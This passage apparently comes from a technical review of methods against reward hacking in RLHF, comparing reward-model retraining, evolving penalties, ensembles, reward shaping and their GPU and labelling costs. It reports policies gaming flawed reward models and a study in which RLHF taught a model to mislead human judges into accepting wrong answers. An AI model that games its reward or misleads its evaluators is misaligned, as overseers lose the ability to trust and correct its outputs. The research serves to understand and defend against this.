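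The next table compares policies trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The dialogue column gives the length-controlled win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the summary column gives the win rate (%) for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model during policy training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Head retrained on its own labels | 31.0 | 66.9 |
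| Hidden states added, no retraining | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M: hidden states and retraining | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Retraining the head on self-generated labels improved results slightly on dialogue but made them considerably worse on summaries. Adding the hidden states without retraining made both results worse, and only doing both improved both. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the dialogue result fell to 25.4 per cent, so the improvement did not come only from the larger network.

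The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent with a Qwen policy and 78.6 per cent with a Llama policy. These are ordinary test pairs from the dataset that supplied the training prompts. Earlier experiments showed that accuracy on such pairs poorly predicts how a reward model behaves on the unusual responses that policy training produces.

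### A reward model that grades its own homework

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest can teach the reward model a superficial difference, because the model learns to push their scores apart even when both are correct or both are wrong. The paper's method, SAVE, instead compares each response with an anchor V(x), an extra output of the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on prompt x.

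SAVE counts a response as good if its score is above the anchor and bad if it is below. Early in training it ignores responses close to the anchor, and later it admits them. The loss then raises the good responses' scores relative to the anchor and lowers the bad ones'. With one response on each side, this loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_good) − V(x)) − log σ(V(x) − r(x, y_bad)).

These labels contain no outside judgement, so they can reinforce a shortcut. In the correctness and length example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) gave a wrong long response a reward of 2.5 and a correct short one a reward of 1. If the policy writes both equally often, the anchor is the average of the two rewards, 1.75. SAVE then labels the wrong response good and the correct one bad, and training widens the gap between their rewards.

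Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that training shifts the policy towards responses that are harder for the reward model, assuming, among other things, that the policy's updates increase the reward model's error. The proof helps explain why the policy's responses might be informative, but it doesn't show that the reward model will label them correctly.

The measured gains are small. SAVE raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model on six benchmarks from 76.0 per cent to 76.7 with one policy and 77.3 with a stronger one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, as R2M does but without using hidden states, gave 76.0 and 76.1 respectively. Further training on existing preference data gave 76.4.

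SAVE still reached 76.5 with the stronger policy frozen, so training on the policy's changing responses accounts for 0.8 of the 1.3 points gained. Using the average score of each group of responses as the anchor lowered accuracy to about 69 per cent, which is hard to explain because SAVE trains its anchor to predict that same average. The method may be sensitive to details of its design.

A new policy trained against the improved reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 per cent for one trained against the original. In the same tests, R2M raised the win rate by only 0.3 and 1.1 points for the two policies, compared with 2.9 to 6.1 points in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The reward models and the evaluation differed, but the larger gains don't hold in every setting.

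Self-labelling can improve a reward model whose errors are inconsistent, because training on many of its own judgements may average out the errors. It seems much less likely to help with misspecification, where the errors are all biased in the same direction.

### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model fixed and add penalties for exploits as they appear. They also test whether retraining the reward model on those exploits would make the penalties unnecessary.

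Their main experiment trains a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model learned from about 30,000 training samples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a penalty leaves the list when no reply triggers it any longer. A smaller language model checks every reply against the list, and the policy's reward is

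r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties the reply triggers).

A second experiment used the same method for short stories, with a public reward model. An outside benchmark measured quality in each task, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The table gives the best score during training and the average near the end.

| Task and reward | Best score | Score near the end |
|---|---|---|
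| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the proxy reward kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Counselling replies averaged more than four of the listed habits, compared with fewer than two when the penalties applied.

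The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so its scores could have favoured the penalised policy. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models judge the same counselling conversations. Both also scored the penalised policy higher near the end of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points.

### The retrained reward model is exploited again

For the retraining test, Baldo and colleagues turned the discovered exploits into preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response triggered no penalty and had an original reward-model score in the top quarter. The rejected response answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, half the number of original training samples.

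The reward model's accuracy on its test set hardly changed, rising from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. When the team trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Adding penalties during training again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

In Baldo and colleagues' study, retraining did not fully remove the habits it was aimed at. At least six of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones, including those for asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and offering a menu of answers. Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones, but their published lists support this only in part.

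The policy also developed new exploits. It sometimes ended a conversation with a single word, such as "Night.", or asked how an exercise had felt before the patient had tried it. Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the rejected responses in the new pairs were probably longer on average. The reward model may therefore have learned to favour short replies too strongly, much as a length penalty can make a reward model mark down useful detail.

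This experiment is good evidence that one round of patching known exploits may not be enough. It is weaker evidence against iterated RLHF in general, for several reasons:

- It covers one task, one private reward model and one round of retraining. The simulated loop improved over about three rounds.
- Nobody collected new human judgements. The labels came from a language model's penalties and the original reward model's scores, so any unlisted bias in those scores could pass into the chosen responses.
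- The lists of exploits depend on which replies the language model happened to read and how it described them, which makes it hard to count how many exploits are really new.

In a fairer test, psychologists would compare the policy's latest replies after each of several rounds. Until someone runs one, the result is best treated as a reason not to assume that a reward model is safe because its training data includes its known exploits.

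The penalties can respond to an exploit only after it has appeared in several replies, and checking every reply adds computation. Like retraining, they also need a competent judge, because they rely on a language model to recognise the exploit.

### When the labellers are misled

Iterated RLHF assumes that people can still judge the policy's new outputs correctly. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a related result for a learned simulator that a policy tries to exploit. They show that repeatedly collecting data where the policy exposes the simulator's errors, and retraining the simulator on those data, converges under suitable conditions. Their data come from the real environment and so are always correct about what happens next, whereas RLHF relies on labellers, who can be wrong.

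*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gives reason for concern. The study asked people to judge, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people accepted its wrong answers more often. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but labellers who compare thousands of responses usually work under time pressure too.

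Retraining can raise labellers' error rate even if their skill never changes. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers and labellers recognise 80 of them. The retrained reward model gives those 80 low scores, and the next policy stops producing answers like them. Only the 20 that labellers cannot recognise remain, so the labellers' error rate on wrong answers rises from 20 to 100 per cent.

Collecting more labels would not solve this, because systematic labelling errors do not average out. A simulation with a gold labeller cannot show the effect of these errors, so the improvement in the simulated rounds is probably close to the best developers can expect.

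Expert raters do not always produce reliable labels. Baldo and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and others in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with shared, calibrated criteria. For qualities such as good counselling, it may be unclear which labels are mistakes.

Labellers can check facts and code as well as read the responses. In the Skywork project, human checking improved the reward model far more when annotators had notes, search engines and other tools. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from having people thoroughly check a smaller sample of the policy's latest responses than from collecting many quick judgements in every round.

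## How much do the extra models, data and training stages cost?

Training a few extra reward models of about 8 billion parameters costs less than one extra policy-training run, and new human labels can cost more than either. A method's cost therefore depends mainly on whether it needs extra policy-training runs or new human labels. The full cost includes human labels, model-generated text, reward-model training, memory and scoring during policy training, extra policy-training runs, and tuning and evaluation.

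Published figures for these items are incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, claim large savings in memory and time for their three-headed reward model but don't report GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Bukharin and colleagues report GPU-hours for both ordinary RLHF and their adversarial method, Adv-RM, so their figures are the unit of comparison here.

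### From 224 to 672 GPU-hours

Bukharin and colleagues used machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 4 hours to train on one machine, or 32 GPU-hours. A policy run took about 12 hours on two machines, or 192 GPU-hours. Ordinary RLHF therefore takes about 224 GPU-hours, a seventh of which goes to the reward model.

They put Adv-RM with two adversarial rounds at 672 GPU-hours. They don't itemise this total, but the following steps add up to it.

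| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| First reward model | 32 |
| Adversarial policy, round 1 | 192 |
| Retrained reward model | 32 |
| Adversarial policy, round 2 | 192 |
| Retrained reward model | 32 |
| Final policy | 192 |
| Total | 672 |

This sum seems to leave out the comparison model, a second reward model used in Adv-RM to judge which high-scoring responses are bad. Training one comparison model of the same size would bring the total to 704, and training a new one for each round would bring it to 736. The omission matters little because the two adversarial policies account for more than half of the total. A developer may also already have a suitable second model, as Bukharin and colleagues did when they attacked public reward models.

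### The same unit for other methods

The next table applies these figures to other methods. Only the totals for plain reward modelling and Adv-RM come from the paper, and the rest is calculated.

| Method | Reward-model training | Policy training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward modelling | 32 | 192 | 224 |
| Three times as many pairs | 96 | 192 | 288 |
| Five reward models | 160 | 192 | 352, before extra scoring |
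| Adv-RM, two rounds | 96 | 576 | 672 |
| Iterated RLHF, two further rounds | 96 | 576 | 672, plus labels |

One more policy run takes as much compute as training six more reward models, so an ensemble of five reward models needs only slightly more than half the compute of Adv-RM, although the ensemble looks more demanding.

The row for tripled data assumes that training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and it leaves out the work of choosing them. RRM, which recombines existing responses, first trains an ordinary reward model, then scores seven times as many pairs as the original dataset contains, and finally trains on 3.4 times the original number. Scoring a pair takes about a third as much computation as training on it. At RRM's proportions, the three steps would take about 32, 75 and 110 GPU-hours, and the total with policy training would be about 410.

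The compute needed for iterated RLHF depends on where each round starts. The 672 GPU-hours cover three full policy runs, each from the original model. If a developer kept training the same policy and split one run of the usual length into three parts, they would need only 288 GPU-hours plus labels. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice in the simulated rounds described earlier, so the shorter schedule gives up some robustness.

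Ensembles can also need longer training for each member. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a full ensemble whose members had only one pass each through the data did not prevent over-optimisation. Their final ensemble took nine passes in total, while their three-headed model took one. If a pass took 32 GPU-hours, as in Adv-RM, the ensemble would take 288 GPU-hours to train and the three-headed model 32. Ahmed and colleagues' models were much smaller, so this estimate uses only their nine-to-one ratio.

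### Scoring and memory during policy training

A full ensemble also has to score every response the policy writes. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. If all the models are the same size, each token in a policy run takes 2 operations per parameter to generate, 2 to run through the reference policy, 2 to run through the reward model and 6 to train on. The reward model thus accounts for 2 of the 12 operations, or a sixth, which corresponds to 32 of the 192 GPU-hours.

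On this estimate, scoring with four more reward models would add 128 GPU-hours, raising the compute for the five-member ensemble from 352 to 480 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because generating text one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently than reading a finished response. Scoring therefore takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations.

Memory is a smaller problem at this scale. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five fills the 80 gigabytes of one A100. One more A100 is a modest addition to a policy training run that uses 16, but a developer with only one or two might not be able to use an ensemble.

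### Tuning often needs policy runs

Totals for a single successful run exclude earlier attempts. Bukharin and colleagues tried four learning rates for their reward models and three values of λ, the weight on the comparison model's score. If each alternative took one full run, the search would add three reward models and two adversarial policies, or 480 GPU-hours, bringing Adv-RM's total to 1,152. Ordinary RLHF also needs the learning-rate search, which would raise its total to 320.

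They also tried three weights for the penalty in their ensemble baseline, which subtracts a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean score. The reward models stay the same, but the developer has to train a policy at each weight to find the best one. With five members, training three policies would raise the total from 352 to 736 GPU-hours.

The same problem affects methods that seem to need almost no extra compute. ODIN, which adds a separate head for length, hardly changes the compute needed to train a reward model, but it has two loss weights to set. Trying three values of each gives nine combinations, and training a reward model and a policy for each combination would take 2,016 GPU-hours in total.

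Developers can avoid some policy training runs by rejecting poor settings beforehand, but held-out accuracy is an unreliable way to identify them, as earlier sections showed. Best-of-n sampling takes less computation than policy training, but it tests a reward model only close to the reference policy. Comparing methods by computation per run therefore undervalues those that work with their published settings relative to those that need retuning for each dataset.

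### What a label costs

Estimates of label prices are based on very different evidence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplied a cloud company's price per word by the length of a summarising task. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of AI feedback, gives the price of having three people label each pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate for human annotation in general. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report what annotators cost in the Skywork project.

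*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which divides an earlier project's bill for crowdworkers by the number of samples the project produced. This figure covers labour only. The paper's price for an AI-labelled pair includes writing the conversation and judging it 32 times.

| Source | Human label, per pair | AI label, per pair |
|---|---|---|
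| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 | About ¥0.01 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.70 | – |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.010 to $0.019 |

(The AI price for *HRLAIF* is arithmetic: a prompt with nine responses has 36 pairs and cost ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 to label. The paper's human cost per prompt, about ¥150, does not match its own price per pair, which gives ¥227.)

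Training on a label costs much less than paying a person for one. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters on 10,000 examples took about an hour and cost about $1.75, or roughly $0.0002 per example. The paper reports $0.00001 per example, which does not follow from its figures. A human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00, about 3,000 to 6,000 times as much.

If an A100 costs $2 an hour, the computing for ordinary RLHF costs $448 and an extra policy run costs $384. Ten thousand new human-labelled pairs would cost $13,000 at $1.30 each, 29 times the computing cost of ordinary RLHF, or $1,000 at $0.10 each. The same number of AI-labelled pairs would cost about $100 to $200 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices.

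This reverses the earlier ranking for any method that needs many new human labels. Two further rounds of iterated RLHF with 10,000 human pairs each would add about $900 in computing costs and $26,000 in labelling costs. Using short policy runs instead of full ones in those rounds would barely change the total.

Large projects can spend far more. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a blog's estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2. In the Skywork project, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would cost at most $350,000 at the top of the reported range. Each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes to verify, and the work lasted about nine months, which is not counted in GPU-hours.

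Evaluation also needs labels. Estimating a win rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent judgements. At $1.30 each, that is roughly $2,000 for each pair of policies people compare, or more than four times the cost of ordinary RLHF.

### What cheaper labels buy

Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and AI-labelled data at equal cost. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on one or the other, first on the chosen responses and then on the pairs with DPO. With AI-labelled data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human pairs, too few to be competitive.

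When the budget for human data rose to $13,000, the best helpfulness result from human data beat the best from AI data for two of the three models. On summaries, human data still did worse for all three. Splitting the budget between human and AI data did not help.

These results support using AI labels for ordinary quality on a small budget, but they provide little evidence about robustness. The experiment used no separate reward model. A language model also judged the answers, so a bias it shared with the labelling model could be mistaken for an improvement. The gains from AI labels levelled off well before $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because one small model wrote all the examples and a single model judged them.

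Cheap AI labels can also be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF*, basic AI labels for mathematics problems were right only 56 per cent of the time. A multi-stage procedure raised this to 80 per cent and increased the price per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Improving labels may therefore cost little if the developer knows where they fail.

The price of generating training text with language models also varies widely. Crome, which rewrites answers one quality at a time, could need about 1.1 million language model calls for 100,000 pairs. At the AI prices in *Balancing the Budget*, those calls would cost $1,100 to $11,000. With open models like those of Banerjee and colleagues, a call costs about $0.0003, for a total of about $330. Crome's lead over RRM shrank by half or more with a smaller generator, so cheaper models may give worse results.

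Adv-RM's pairs look less cheap on the same scale, even though nobody labels them. Each round uses 192 GPU-hours on an adversary to find about 1,000 useful pairs. That comes to $0.38 per pair, which is within the price range for human labels. Paying people to check those pairs would add between $100 and $1,300 to the round's $448 cost. This is affordable, but at the upper end it would nearly quadruple the cost of the round.

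### A reward model nine times the size of the policy

Reward-model training also takes a larger share of the compute when the reward model is much larger than the policy. If training time grows in proportion to model size, a 48-billion-parameter reward model would take 192 GPU-hours on the same data, which equals the training time of the 8-billion-parameter policy, and a 72-billion-parameter one would take 288.

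In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used a reward model of that larger size to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report their RLHF runs in training steps and give no GPU-hours. To show the effect of reward model size, they trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each with the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

Policies trained with the smallest reward model tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while those trained with the largest wrote answers of much steadier length. The largest also gave the best style-adjusted results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3 per cent higher with the largest than with the smallest.

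Training with the smallest reward model needed extra measures to stay stable. With a KL penalty, the policy peaked at step 350 before collapsing. Changing how the loss averages over tokens moved the peak to step 550, and limiting extreme rewards moved it to step 950. The last change raised the Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-adjusted score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra steps may have improved style more than substance.

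With the largest reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy did slightly better without these measures than with them. In this case, a developer could either use a larger reward model or adjust policy training. Scoring with the larger model may also take less compute than its size suggests. When the policy reasons at length before answering, most of its text is reasoning, and the reward model normally processes only the final answer.

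Another precaution Wang, Lee and colleagues took required almost no extra resources. They drew their RLHF prompts from the preference dataset, because prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable. They also excluded mathematics and competitive programming, because early runs that included mathematics prompts lost 2 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. This narrows the range of tasks RLHF covers, which is acceptable when later stages cover mathematics and code with rewards that software can check.

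More preference data did not always help. One of their reward models started from a checkpoint that another team had already trained on about 15 million comparisons. It led early in training but finished at 94.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 95.2 per cent for the one that started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their own dataset had only 82,000 pairs, of which 46,000 came from two public collections of human annotations. Replacing those 46,000 pairs at $1.30 each would cost about $60,000.

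### A reward model that someone else paid for

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, which Chang and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids the costs of new human labels and reward-model training by using an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The Skywork team had already paid for the labels to be checked, and anyone who downloads the model benefits from that work.

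The remaining costs come from policy training. RLHF ran on eight machines with eight H200 processors each, plus a ninth machine for the reward model. If four more reward models each needed its own machine, the total would rise from nine machines to 13, or by 44 per cent.

Chang and colleagues also had to find prompts that the borrowed reward model could score reliably. They considered three public datasets and ran training comparisons:

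- An unfiltered set of short conversations damaged coding and instruction following, so they removed examples with empty or otherwise defective responses.
- A more varied set, HelpSteer3, was hard for the reward model to score, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model could not tell reliably whether an answer met all the constraints.

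The developers chose about 76,000 prompts from the filtered conversations and added a length penalty that lowers the reward of overlong responses when that reward is positive. They therefore did not rely on a carefully checked reward model alone to control length. The win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent, and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. Without a run that leaves out the penalty, we can't tell how much it contributed to these gains.

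RLHF probably used a small share of the whole recipe's compute. Supervised fine-tuning took about 832 machine-days, or 160,000 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues do not give a running time for RLHF, but even ten days on its nine machines would take 17,000 GPU-hours, about a ninth as much as fine-tuning. A developer of this size could do several extra policy runs, but those runs may take most of the compute available to a small team that starts from an already fine-tuned model.

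### Which costs come back with the next policy

A developer can spread the cost of a reward model over several policies if it stays accurate on their outputs. That accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those the reward model has seen, so in *Llama 2* (2023) Meta's developers gathered new preference data using the latest model before each new round of tuning. In the last column below, "No" means that the method itself requires no new payment, assuming the old reward model still works.

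| Method | What it adds | When the developer pays | Again for each new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Reward-model runs, memory and scoring | Before and during policy training | Memory and scoring |
| Averaged weights | Reward-model runs | Before | No |
| Several heads | Very little | Before | No |
| Adapters on one backbone | Adapter runs and scoring | Before and during | Scoring |
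| RRM | Recombined pairs, scoring them, and a second, longer reward-model run | Before | No |
| Crome | Language model calls, checks and a second reward-model run | Before | No |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Human and AI labels, and many reward-model runs | Before | No, and other developers can reuse the model |
| Adv-RM | An adversarial policy run and a reward-model run per round, and a comparison model | Before | No, but a new reward model needs new attacks |
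| REFORM | Guided generation and a second reward-model run | Before | No |
| Adversarial reward auditing | Training the Hacker and Auditor, then a small check on each response | Before and during | The check |
| ODIN, InfoRM and CausalRM | Small extra layers and tuning runs | Before | No, unless the settings need retuning |
| HARVE | Labelled examples of known exploits | After reward-model training | No, but new exploits need new examples |
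| Iterated RLHF | Labels, a reward-model run and more policy training per round | Between policy runs | Yes |
| Evolving penalties | Language models that look for exploits and check every reply | During | Yes |

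## Do robust reward models beat cheaper safeguards in policy training?

Published comparisons do not show that robust reward models reliably beat safeguards that need fewer resources in policy training, but most tests that favour the safeguards come from the researchers who proposed them. The safeguards leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the policy learns from its scores. Most add very little computation to a training run. Because the safeguards add no information about what people want, they can only limit how much the policy gains from scores that may be wrong.

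### What the KL penalty cannot limit

The KL penalty limits the damage from reward model errors when very large overestimates are extremely rare, but it can fail when the errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the reference policy's responses by at least t points is 1/t². It overrates the responses above that threshold by an average of 2t points. A policy can move a small share of its output onto those responses and leave the rest unchanged.

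| Threshold t | Share of output moved | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | About 20 | 0.60 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 200 | 0.13 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 2,000 | 0.02 nats |

The reward grows while the penalty shrinks, so no choice of the constant τ prevents this. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow an average error of at most 0.2 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa and others, proves more generally that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence and are no better than the reference policy.

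The same paper found that the reward models it examined were consistent with light tails. A policy also has to sample a response before it can learn to repeat it, and the responses in the last row occur about once in a trillion samples. The possibility of heavy tails means that the KL penalty offers no general guarantee, but heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen in ordinary experiments.

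A more common problem is that the KL penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and tried six KL settings, including no penalty. With the setting they selected, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries reached 55.8 per cent during training but ended at 21.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward itself. They point out that recent reasoning models have trained successfully without the penalty. But both of their examples used rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence of how a policy behaves when it trains against a learned reward.

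### Rewards that level off

Another safeguard limits how much reward a single response can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the score r(x, y) with

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model prefers the policy's response to the reference one. PAR can average over several reference responses, but one per prompt was enough in the experiments.

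Suppose the reference response scores 0. One policy always writes a response that scores 3, while another alternates between an exploit that scores 8 and an ordinary response that scores 0. The second policy has the higher average score, at 4 against 3, but under PAR the first has the higher average reward, at 0.95 against 0.75. PAR also removes the heavy-tail problem. Because each reward lies between 0 and 1, changing 0.1 per cent of a policy's responses can raise its average reward by at most 0.001.

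But PAR keeps responses in the same order. The exploit still gets a reward of 0.9997, compared with 0.95 for the response that scores 3, so a policy would gain slightly by writing the exploit every time.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts. The table shows each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

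| Reward | Win rate (%) | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

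WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, did well, but two simple changes to the scores did better. Clipping failed completely, so limiting the reward was not enough by itself. The clipping range moves with the average score, so the rewards can keep growing as the policy learns.

The plain policy ended up losing almost every comparison, so this is a test of whether the other methods avoid the same collapse. A developer who stopped the plain run earlier would have had a better policy. ODIN is designed to stop a policy from padding its answers, yet its answers were the longest of all. Either the policy found another exploit or this version of ODIN was poorly tuned.

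PAR's advantage also depends on the training algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this harder. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less with GRPO, which suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable.

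### Discounting scores that could easily flip

Ono and colleagues start from the fact that, in GRPO, the sign of a response's advantage (its score minus the group's average) determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If a small change to the reward model would reverse that sign, the update is unreliable.

Their method, SignCert-PO, considers changes only to the reward model's last layer, which computes the score from a hidden state h_j. Let A_j be the advantage of response j and h̄ the group's average hidden state. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that brings the advantage to zero has size

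Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets how large a change to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but one is 1 unit from the group's average hidden state and the other is 4 units away. Their values of Δ are 2 and 0.5. With ε = 1, the first response keeps half its advantage, while the second's advantage changes from 2 to −2, so the policy learns to avoid that response.

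The method therefore reverses some updates and weakens others. Ono and colleagues set ε as a percentile of Δ in each batch. At the 40th percentile, which worked best for their 1-billion-parameter policy, the method reverses 40 per cent of updates.

The table compares SignCert-PO with BSPO, AdvPO and an ensemble of three reward models. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the training data, and AdvPO lowers rewards that seem uncertain given the reward model's training data. Each figure is a win rate (%) against reference responses, according to a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

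| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
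| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in four of these five settings and took no longer per step than plain training. The gain was largest for the weakest reward model and disappeared for summaries with Qwen 1.5B. Much of the 39-point gain in the first column came from preventing a collapse late in training. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 per cent, only about 6 points above the peak of plain training.

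Most of that gain doesn't depend on the hidden states. A simpler version that uses only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 per cent, so ignoring or reversing near-ties accounts for about 33 of the 39 points. This is consistent with the method's difficulty in reversing confident errors. If the reward model strongly prefers long answers, for example, padded answers can have a large Δ and keep most of their advantage.

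The ensemble did worse than plain training on the summary task but better on the instruction task. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. In a check with three full-sized members, the Pythia policy's win rate was still only 5.9 per cent, so the members' smaller size does not explain the poor result. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the same gold win rate they report, and many of the results for the competing methods come from a single run.

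### Hedging against regret

Wang and colleagues treat the learned reward as one of many possible rewards. For each prompt, they consider every reward r′ whose differences from the learned reward r add up to at most δ over all responses. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), chooses the policy π that minimises

the largest value, over all such r′, of [best possible average reward under r′ − π's average reward under r′].

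The expression in brackets is the regret, or how much better another policy would have done if r′ were the true reward. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead maximises the policy's lowest average reward over the same set. Unlike taking an ensemble's minimum, DRO needs only one reward model because it uses hypothetical errors in that model's rewards.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. Plain training eventually puts all the probability on the first response. DRRO gives the three responses probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and DRO gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the regret of each policy if the first reward is right, too high or too low.

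| True rewards | Plain | DRRO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Largest possible regret | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

DRRO has the lowest worst-case regret, but DRO does better in the second row, where the reward model overrates the response it scores highest, as happens in over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's policy achieves at least as much true reward as DRO's when the reward model ranks all responses correctly. But plain training would do even better in that case, so the theorem is not a reason to use DRRO.

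In its simplest form, DRRO adds a bonus δ during training to the reward of the response with the largest value of r − δπ, where r is the response's reward and π is its current probability. If three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, δ is 2, and the policy always writes the first response, these values are 1, 2 and 0. The second response gets the bonus, which raises its reward to 4, and the policy starts writing it more often. When the first two responses have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, both values are 1.5 and the two are balanced. DRRO therefore discourages the policy from relying on a single response, without marking any response as suspicious.

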